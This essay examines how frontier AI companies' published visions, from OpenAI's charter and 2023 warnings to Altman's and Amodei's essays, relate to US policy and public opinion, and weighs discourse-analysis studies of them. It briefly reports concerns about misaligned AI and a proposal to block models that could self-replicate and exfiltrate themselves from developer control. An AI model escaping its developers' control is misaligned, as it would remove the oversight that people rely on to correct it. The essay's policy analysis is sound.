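# What AI companies say about the future, and how it affects laws and public opinion

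## Background: the companies, their visions and how influence can be shown

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People at these companies publish accounts of the future, describing what AI will do for medicine and work, how soon, who will control it, and whether humanity will come through it safely. Some of these accounts run to ten thousand words and hardly mention a product. Scholars study them as a kind of political speech, because the people who write them also raise money, hire scarce specialists and advise the governments that regulate their companies. It is much harder to establish whether the accounts have changed any law, or many people's minds, than to establish what they contain.

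### Who writes, and for whom

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. Companies make such promises to researchers choosing an employer as much as to the public. On another OpenAI web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the mission statement appears a little above the careers section.

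Essays by chief executives have become the most prominent way for AI companies to present their visions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic post theirs on personal websites and write for readers with no technical background, but they usually have other audiences too. Amodei gave reporters his 38-page essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, before publishing it in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), published the day the essay came out, assessed it as a set of recommendations for state and federal lawmakers. When Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also released two policy frameworks, one on regulating frontier AI and one on job losses, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like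 a Cold War playbook*.

The companies also address lawmakers directly. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described OpenAI as a non-profit working to make sure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity", and listed a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2 among its contributions. In a passage aimed at investors in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) conceded that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributed the purchases to OpenAI's belief in a future of universal prosperity.

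Essays are only part of what AI leaders say in public. For *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words by 19 leading AI executives and investors, and found 32. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had written none that qualified. They reach the public through posts, interviews and podcasts, so research on essays mostly covers the leaders who like to write them.

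### Terms that the companies define differently

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The companies do not share a more exact definition, and OpenAI has used more than one. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its vision page describes systems "generally smarter than humans". An economist could at least try to check the charter's version against the labor market, but it is hard to see how anyone would check the other. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies.

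Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, opposes a rush to build it and notes that many leading AI companies have made building it a stated goal. The word gained a second sense in the United States in September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI in general. A federal memo can now use "SI" for a program that sorts mail. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". Developers still mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

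Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check its work. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman set a stricter standard, a robust guarantee that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misalignment is the social media feed, whose algorithms keep people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Misaligned AI is one possible cause, and a dictator with perfectly obedient AI might be another.

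### Three narratives, often in one text

In the abundance narrative, AI will bring great wealth, health and knowledge for everyone. Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is "well within grasp".

In the inevitability narrative, somebody is certain to build advanced AI, so the only choice is who builds it and how. Amodei writes that "If one company does not build it, others will do so". This becomes the race narrative when the other builder is a rival country, usually China. Amodei adds that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

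In the existential-stakes narrative, AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so how people build it matters more than almost anything else. Amodei, for example, calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger".

That essay also describes abundance, a "hugely better world" on the far side of the danger. Existential danger alone would be a reason not to build the technology, while the prospect of abundance is a reason to build it quickly. If building it is also inevitable, the remaining option is for careful people to build it first, under some rules, which is roughly what Amodei concludes. He wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and use the lead they gain to build more carefully. Although he thinks the technology will inevitably be built, he rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable,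 from first principles.

Amodei's policy argument therefore depends on his claim that AI development cannot be stopped. A reader who accepts everything he writes about benefits and dangers, but thinks governments could agree to stop, should favor a very different policy. Amodei thinks they could not because the recipe for building AI is simple, its economic and military value is enormous, and there is no means of enforcing an agreement. These are claims about markets and states that evidence could support or undermine.

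*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) combines visions in another way. It compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and sets the goal of a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, but it also calls for an international organization that could slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. In ten of the 14 texts he analyzed, Pérez-Urbina found both utopian promises and claims that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. His category is broader than the inevitability narrative, because a person can believe that technology drives progress without believing that nobody could stop a particular technology.

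### How discourse analysts read a sentence

Discourse analysts systematically study how writers present the world, including whom they show as acting and what they leave out. Critical discourse analysts also ask whose power these choices serve. Many follow the linguist Norman Fairclough's three-stage procedure. The analyst first describes the text's vocabulary and grammar, then interprets how the text came about and how readers could understand it, and finally explains why people in that position, at that time, write that way.

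Near the start of his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that humanity is about to be handed "almost unimaginable power". He then calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield that power.

Amodei's sentence presents humanity only as the recipient of this power and doesn't say who is handing it over, although the people building the technology include him and his staff. He states its arrival as fact, writing "is about to" without a "may" or "if", and expresses doubt only in the second half, about institutions rather than the technology. He leaves out alternatives such as refusing the power, delaying it or accepting it gradually. The title also makes the change seem unavoidable, since nobody chooses whether to go through adolescence. If immense power is coming to people who may not be ready for it, those who can foresee it and understand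 how it works gain authority, and chief executives of AI companies are well placed to claim that authority.

This is a fair reading of the sentence, but parts of it would be unfair to the essay as a whole. About a page later, Amodei writes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. The sentence doesn't say who is advancing AI, but the essay names Anthropic as a company whose own AI is speeding up work on the next generation of systems. The sentence also leaves out the option of stopping, which Amodei discusses in the essay and argues at some length cannot work.

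Linguists have long complained that critical discourse analysts tend to find what their politics lead them to expect, that they pick the quotations that suit them, and that they infer effects on readers without asking any readers. The example illustrates all three complaints.

Fixing the procedure in advance is part of the answer. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) asked the same questions of every text they compared: what future it describes, who wins and loses in it, whether AI continues history or breaks with it, and how much room is left for human choice. This makes the readings comparable, but with only one text for each camp, the results still depend heavily on which texts were chosen. Pérez-Urbina went further by publishing his rules for choosing authors and texts, then coding individual sentences for signs of what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an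 excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

Pérez-Urbina scores a text by counting codes per thousand words, with double weight for those he considers central. In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a double-weight code and four with a single-weight code. That is three and two per thousand words, so the text scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The way its author responds to critics adds 2 points, bringing the total in favor of the doctrine to 10. Adherence is this total minus the total against the doctrine. If the total against is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5. Balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, 5/15, or about 0.33, on a scale from 0 (entirely one-sided) to 0.5 (even). Other researchers can now see where they would have coded differently, but somebody still has to decide what a sentence means and which codes count double. Pérez-Urbina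 treats the scores as a guide to where closer reading is worthwhile.

An analyst can call an executive blind for ignoring the risks of AI or tactical for admitting them, but an interpretation that fits either way explains very little. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) suggests checking whether the admission narrows the claims that follow or opens up a real alternative. Analysts can still disagree. Barkett finds that the admissions in Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI do neither, while Pérez-Urbina counts the same essay as optimism tempered by serious counterarguments.

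Barkett says his study describes how companies produce their visions and offers no evidence on how audiences receive them. Pérez-Urbina declines to speculate about effects on readers. This is the right answer to the third complaint, but it means that a study of this kind cannot by itself show influence.

### Imaginaries and expectations

Two ideas from the social study of science explain why these texts might have influence. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. They had nation-states in mind. Examples include the US government's "Atoms for Peace" program and South Korea's plans for national development through nuclear power. An imaginary is both a forecast and a view of how people ought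 to live. Once institutions have organized themselves around it, people stop seeing it as one option among several.

Barkett applies the concept to AI companies because, he argues, their leaders' essays, like a government's science policy, set the terms in which people picture the future and present one institution as its steward. He worries that companies are less accountable than governments, which voters can remove. An essay on a personal website is publicly performed, but that doesn't show that people hold its vision collectively. Barkett accepts this objection and treats the essays as attempts to create an imaginary. The related term "vanguard vision" may fit them better. It refers to a future put forward by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to define it before a wider public has agreed.

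The sociology of expectations describes a more concrete mechanism, in which a promise about a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Altman's explanation of OpenAI's spending fits this pattern. He argues that belief in universal prosperity justifies buying the computing power OpenAI needs to deliver it. The mechanism can work without anyone lying, but many well-funded promises still fail.

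A skeptic from a business school might say that the essays are just signaling, with talk of inevitability supporting the company's valuation and talk of humanity keeping regulators friendly. Barkett accepts much of this but thinks it incomplete, because the essays also help create the role of authorized steward, as well as expressing that steward's interests. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence from outside the essays, such as officials who began to treat a chief executive as a steward after reading one.

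### Text, uptake and effect

Researchers use close reading and coding to analyse a company's text, and they study its uptake by tracing where its words or proposals reappear in speeches, bills, orders or news reports. They look for matching wording and citations, and use meeting calendars and lobbying disclosures to find out who spoke to whom before a draft changed. Distinctive wording is much stronger evidence of influence than common wording, because anyone might call AI "transformative", but an unusual definition or a specific numerical threshold usually comes from a particular source.

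An effect is a change in a law or an opinion that would not have happened without the narrative. Here researchers have three main tools:

- Process tracing follows one decision through its drafts, memos and meetings, and checks whether each link in the supposed chain left the traces it should have. It needs records that governments often keep closed for years.
- Comparison sets places or periods where the narrative was prominent beside similar ones where it was not. The trouble is finding cases that differ in little else.
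- Randomized experiments assign some people to read a message and others not to. They give the cleanest evidence of cause, but about opinions in a survey, and nobody can randomly assign a legislature.

The renaming of AI shows that a government can take up a term without changing the law. Trump signed the executive order after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Companies had used the term "super intelligence" for their most ambitious goal, but it became the government's name for the whole field. That looks like uptake, although the term is older than the companies and Trump's explanation, that "people are calling it that", does not identify a source. Existing legal definitions stayed the same, as the lawyer Dickey pointed out the next day in *AI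 by any other name*.

Timing can also mislead. Amodei published his policy essay on June 11, 2026. The next day, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models and required the company to suspend foreign users' access to them. The essay came first, but one day is very little time for an essay to produce a government order, and officials were also concerned about the models themselves.

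Oldenburg and Papyshev see the assumptions of AI manifestos in the European Union's AI Act and in a 2023 US executive order, but they say they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. They recommend interviewing the people involved. Without such evidence, a resemblance between a manifesto and a law does not show that the manifesto influenced the law, because several other explanations can account for it.

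A shift in policy may be a response to a change in the technology itself. An official who watches a new model write working software can become interested in regulation without reading an essay, and the same model may have prompted the essay. If policy shifts after the release of a model, and not after the publication of a text, that is evidence against the text's influence.

Other people may have made the same claim before an AI company did. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, before OpenAI existed. A senator who warns of runaway AI may have got the idea from either of them, or from a film, rather than from a company.

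Officials may also have wanted the policy already and found the companies' language convenient. In a 2022 comparison of national AI strategies, Bareis and Katzenbach found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. These governments were using the inevitability narrative before the chief executives published their essays in 2024.

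Politics can also influence what companies say. Pérez-Urbina attributes the executives' growing enthusiasm after 2022 partly to politics, including competition with China and the priorities of the new Trump administration. If that is right, a phrase that appears in both a company essay and an executive order may have started with the government, and only dated drafts from both sides would show who used it first.

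## 2015 to 2023: from founding promises to warnings of extinction

OpenAI began in December 2015, partly as a response to Google, which owned DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. It was the only major company openly trying to build AGI at the time, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, former OpenAI employees and others asked two state attorneys general to stop a restructuring of OpenAI. Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, seem to have shared DeepMind's ambition, but they objected to its being owned by a company answerable to shareholders.

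### The founding promises

OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit working for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, but according to *Not for Private Gain*, the non-profit eventually raised only $130.5 million in donations.

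OpenAI's founders found it hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". They also thought it hard to predict when such AI would come within reach, but they assumed that it would. "When it does", they wrote, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. This was their reason for founding OpenAI, and it would have been much weaker with "if" in place of "when".

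Conn (2015) reproduced the press release the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. In that copy, OpenAI says it wants AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the phrase now ends at "possible". Someone may have edited the page later, or OpenAI may have issued two versions. Openness and safety soon came into conflict, and by 2018 OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

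On an early web page, written when it employed 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI instead committed to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else achieve that. The promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it follows naturally from this goal. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

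The promise applied only if the rival project was "value-aligned", safety-conscious and close to success, which OpenAI said would typically mean a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge of whether a rival's values qualified. Its founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted the leading laboratory, so they were unlikely to decide that that laboratory's values qualified.

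The principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not include the promise, as Desmarais (2026) noted when she compared them with the charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI could go back to competing after such a joint delay, whereas under the charter it would have let the other project finish first.

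In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything," Altman (2021) turned from who should build AI to who should own what it produces. He predicted that software that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within the next decade, and later do almost everything, including scientific discovery. The price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero, and power would shift from workers to owners. He proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay every adult citizen each year. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value annually, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land.

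Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15 percent, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that amount, divided among 250 million adults, comes to about $13,600 each per year, close to his figure of $13,500.

The danger in this essay is inequality. Altman wrote that if policy did not adapt, most people would "end up worse off than they are today". He did not discuss whether the machines themselves might be unsafe, though OpenAI had made long-term safety one of its commitments three years earlier. He called both the revolution and the changes "unstoppable", mostly because technology has progressed exponentially in the past. In his account, governments can choose the tax but not whether the technology arrives. Karpf's *Let's tap the brakes on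 this AI hype* called the essay "a manifesto of sorts" and placed it among the rhetorical tropes that have recurred throughout the history of the modern internet.

Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, whom Altman thanked for reviewing drafts, founded Anthropic that same year with Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff. They justified starting another company by arguing that researchers can study the safety of the most capable models only if they have them, so people who took the dangers seriously needed to build some. Anthropic explained this argument at length in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023).

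### The argument for building it first

Altman had made the argument before OpenAI existed, in a 2015 message quoted in *Not for Private Gain*. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "someone other than Google" should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and whose staff would earn startup-like pay if it worked. He added that the project would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it.

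With its steps written out, the argument that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic shared looks roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. How well it goes depends heavily on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful, or better motivated, than the people who would otherwise lead.
4. Nobody can do much about the outcome without working at the frontier.
5. So we should build it, and preferably be first.

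OpenAI explicitly claimed in its charter that it had to work at the frontier of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". DeepMind's founders had nobody to overtake, so they did not need to compare themselves with a worse developer.

The claim that somebody will build AGI anyway is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that AGI will arrive at about the same time whatever the founders do. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2045 without a new laboratory and in 2035 with it. AGI is inevitable in both cases, but the new laboratory leaves the world ten fewer years to learn how to make it safe. To justify joining in, the founders needed the stronger claim to be true, or their own carefulness to be worth more than the lost years. Altman's "almost definitely not" is about whether AI will ever come, not how soon.

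The founders also had to stay careful while they raced, and racing cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It capped investors' returns, left the non-profit in control, and had investors and employees sign agreements putting the charter ahead of their own stakes. Altman later recalled somebody's remark that as a non-profit "not enough will happen", while as a for-profit "too much will happen". The safeguards were a serious attempt to deal with this problem. But the founders had thought Google was the wrong company to build the technology because of its duty to investors, and four years after founding OpenAI they needed investors too.

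Another problem is that any group that trusts itself more than it trusts the current leader can use the same argument. OpenAI's founders used it about Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build frontier models of their own. If every careful group reasons this way, several laboratories end up competing, and each has less time for safety work. The charter's promise to assist a rival was a sensible remedy, since it would have merged two competitors when one was close to building AGI, but it did not bind the other laboratories.

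The founders may still have been right. Computing was getting cheaper, deep learning was working, and other companies might well have scaled up their models a year or two later without OpenAI. If so, a laboratory with some commitment to safety may have been better than one without. But this argument depends on estimates of how soon other companies would have scaled up and of the character of the laboratories involved, and the founding texts hardly discuss either.

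### The warnings of 2023

In February 2023, about three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and societal disruption. It said that, further ahead, a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. OpenAI noted that some people in the field considered such risks fictitious, but said it would act "as if these risks are existential".

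OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" made "society and the developers of AGI" jointly responsible for handling the risks of AGI. It said that laboratories should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that major governments should have insight into the largest training runs. It gave no date for two stricter measures, saying only that "at some point" it might be important for outsiders to review a system before its training began, and for the most advanced laboratories to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

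OpenAI wanted freedom for itself to keep releasing products. It argued that people and institutions adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to a powerful system that arrives suddenly, and that developers learn from each release. The argument is reasonable, and the approach it supports is also the company's business. OpenAI offered its own structure as a reason for trust, citing the cap on returns, the non-profit's control and the promise to assist a rival.

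The company also wrote that, because the upside was so great, it was not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Few people were proposing a permanent stop. The Future of Life Institute's open letter the following month asked for a six-month moratorium on training the largest models, to which OpenAI's argument did not apply. OpenAI also thought that slowing down "at critical junctures" would likely be important.

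On May 16 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He said that regulation would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" and suggested that the government license and test models above a threshold of capability. He was much less definite about what the risks were. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then said Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was.

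Altman answered about jobs, saying he expected AI to automate some entirely and to create better ones. He advised the senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He was more specific later in the hearing, SecurityWeek reported, when he proposed that a regulator block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves out of their developers' control.

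OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wanted Congress to create a new agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he would accept either an American or a global body. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that he was not interested in running it.

Altman asked for OpenAI to be the government's partner in writing and updating safety requirements. He told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks", and that it had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release. A testing requirement would therefore have resembled what OpenAI said it already did. As an alternative to licensing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, who sat beside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and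 leave the technology itself alone.

Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which openly discussed existential risk. They thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much capabilities grew each year. They said the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to audit the largest AI efforts, test them and restrict what they deployed. They wrote that how to make a superintelligence safe was still "an open research question".

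OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" proposed that companies and open-source projects remain free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. Small competitors would have benefited longest from this exemption, since they would have taken the longest to reach the threshold. The exemption would probably also have covered the products OpenAI was then selling, because the paper judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. The stricter rules would have applied to future systems, including OpenAI's.

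Near the end, the three founders explained why they were building the technology at all. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is growing fast, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

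This is the fullest defense of inevitability that OpenAI published in these years, but some of its arguments are stronger than others. The argument about falling costs is strong, because inspectors can find a few giant data centers much more easily than thousands of small ones. The appeal to the technological path adds nothing, because the dispute is about whether the world has to stay on that path. The number of builders was growing, but OpenAI had helped to cause that growth. Marcus had told the senators the week before that competition from OpenAI and Microsoft over search engines had forced Google's parent company, Alphabet, "to rush out products and de-emphasize safety".

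This defense also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the proposal. An agency that could track computing and energy use well enough to enforce a speed limit would have much of what it needed to enforce a halt. Countries might cheat less on a limit than on a halt, because a limit would still let them enjoy most of the benefits. That may be right, but then the obstacle to a halt is what governments would agree to, which can change.

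The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the shortest of the four texts, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at publication. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called them a "historic coalition".

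The heads of three companies signed this warning about their own work. It states the danger plainly but leaves out who should mitigate the risk, and how. It also leaves out who creates the risk. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons helps to blur this, because pandemics can happen without anyone building them, while states build nuclear weapons on purpose.

There is an innocent explanation for the vagueness. The Center for AI Safety wanted to open up discussion and show how many people shared the concern, and each added measure would have reduced the number of signatures. The signatories include a congressman, a climate campaigner and professors in China, who probably could not have agreed on a bill. In the statement, the companies did not ask for anything for themselves or promise anything.

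Altman told senators that AI could go "quite wrong" and within two weeks signed a statement about extinction. He was probably adjusting to his audience rather than changing his views, since the remark that Blumenthal quoted was already an extinction warning. This is a reason to compare what an executive says in several places before deciding what the company's message is.

### What discourse analysts found

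Two studies attempt such a comparison. Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, analyzed 44 texts by and about OpenAI. They included blog posts, congressional testimony, leaked emails, patents and court filings, along with podcasts and long articles in magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *Wired*. The researchers asked what work the idea of inevitability does, and for whom. They concluded that OpenAI's leaders want to be seen as both the creator and the gatekeeper of AGI, and that they draw on anxieties and ideals in four areas:

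- National security, where OpenAI describes a new Cold War between China and the Western democracies.
- The Silicon Valley ideals of "freedom" and "openness", which it sets against the threat of superintelligence.
- Its own change from a non-profit to a commercial company, which it justifies by the mission.
- Global problems, for which it offers AI as the solution.

Nieborg and colleagues argue that because OpenAI defines the dangers, it also gets to define the remedies, including "self-beneficial constraints", or regulation that suits the company. *Governance of superintelligence*, which they quote, supports this fairly well, because in it the same three people describe the threat, propose the agency and suggest where its authority should begin.

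Their conclusion about inevitability is bolder. They reason that nobody can know every possible choice and course of action, so they treat AI's inevitability more as "an object of desire" than as a fact. That standard is too strict for a forecast, because under it nobody could call anything in politics inevitable, or even nearly so. OpenAI's claim in May 2023 was also more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests, since the founders said that stopping would be risky and difficult and gave reasons. Those reasons might be bad, but a critic would have to answer them to show that.

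The conference paper does not list the 44 texts or describe how the researchers coded them, so nobody else can check the selection. Pooling texts from a decade also hides changes over time. The paper's example of the Chinese threat comes from an OpenAI document of January 2025. Neither of OpenAI's two 2023 posts mentions China, although one refers to "an autocratic regime" and Altman told the Senate that US leadership was critical. The race with China seems to have become prominent in OpenAI's public case later than its warnings about superintelligence.

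In *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Molina Avila (2025) asked how far OpenAI's talk of existential threats obscures the harm AI is already doing, such as bias, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. She used the linguist Ruth Wodak's discourse-historical approach, a form of critical discourse analysis that brings in as much background as possible. It involves asking how a text names people and things, what qualities it gives them, what arguments it contains, whose perspective it takes, and whether the wording intensifies or softens the point. She applied this method to Altman's part of the Senate hearing, two 2023 interviews with OpenAI executives, and the safety pages on the company's website in June 2024.

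She reports three patterns. OpenAI presents AI as a source of both salvation and catastrophe, which makes the technology seem necessary and the company seem to be acting responsibly. It spreads responsibility among governments, users and society as a whole. It also describes AI as the latest stage of one long technological revolution, which makes it seem hard to refuse.

Her evidence on responsibility is good. Altman told the senators that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" but that "tool users do as well", and that society as a whole somehow sets the values to which AI systems are aligned. Close reading suits a finding like this because anyone can check in the transcript whom Altman holds responsible for what.

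The claim that OpenAI hides present harms behind future ones is harder to support. Molina Avila tagged 56 passages for inevitability, 54 for future scenarios and 79 for OpenAI's view of risk, but she had no code for present harms, so her counts can't be used to compare attention to present and future harms. Her thesis also fits the hearing poorly. When Altman was invited to talk about extinction, he talked about jobs, and he described the use of AI to manipulate voters, with an election due the next year, as one of his "areas of greatest concern". She quotes his line that AI could go "quite wrong" as shifting attention to extreme future risks, but he said it only after Marcus pressed for an answer. The website supports her thesis better, although one of the pages she sampled introduced OpenAI's research program on superintelligence, where readers would not expect much about present-day bias.

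She acknowledges that different analysts can draw different conclusions from the same texts, and writes that her aim is to bring neglected viewpoints into the debate, not to generalize. She also calls the discourse strategic, which is a claim about motive, but word patterns alone cannot show whether Altman was calculating, sincere or both.

Her claims about policy are predictions. She writes that OpenAI's emphasis "could lead" to rules that put distant risks ahead of present harms. As evidence that lawmakers regarded OpenAI as unusually responsible, she cites a senator's remark that companies were coming to the government with a "Stop me before I innovate again" message, but this could equally have been a joke at their expense. A comment from the same hearing is better evidence. According to Hendrix, after Altman described his worst fears, the chairman, Blumenthal, hoped that the rest of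 the industry would "follow the example" that OpenAI and IBM had set. Altman evidently had Blumenthal's goodwill, but only the orders and bills that followed can show whether regulators neglected present harms as she predicted.

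## 2023: what governments took from the warnings

### A licensing plan in the Senate

In early September 2023, less than four months after Altman's testimony, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, published a short outline for an AI law. The outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), begins with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Under these rules, which were much like those Altman had asked for, developers would have to register their models, test them before release and report serious incidents.

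However, the senators wanted to license less capable models than OpenAI did. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, while OpenAI's founders had wanted to exempt systems of roughly that strength. The senators also wanted to license models for facial recognition and other high-risk uses, let people sue AI companies for harm, and make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. They asked for conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

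Blumenthal had most of this in mind before he heard any witness. In his opening remarks in May, which Hendrix transcribed, he called for testing, disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers, limits on the most dangerous uses and liability for harm. He also described Section 230 as a mistake not to repeat. Minutes later, Altman mentioned licenses, which Blumenthal had not. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker were among those who backed a federal AI agency at the same hearing.

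Licensing is the provision most likely to have come from a company, but by September Blumenthal and Hawley could have gotten the idea from several people. Marcus proposed a safety review modeled on drug approval the same day Altman testified, and the director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested a licensing agency to a House committee in June. Senator Michael Bennet had proposed a federal commission for digital platforms a year before Altman's testimony. Altman probably made the idea more respectable, since legislators rarely hear a chief executive ask to be licensed.

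Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but Congress never enacted the framework.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for shared beliefs rather than shared provisions. She coded statements from the subcommittee's six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: AI has tremendous potential benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values.

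Her examples show that senators and executives shared these beliefs, but not that the senators got them from the executives. She pairs William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker, who said there was no way to put it back. But Booker spoke in May and Dally in September. Blumenthal and Durbin also gave their opening statements before Altman gave his, and Blumenthal's mentioned the promise of curing cancer while Durbin's listed AI's benefits. The senators may have picked up these ideas from the industry earlier, but the hearings can't show that.

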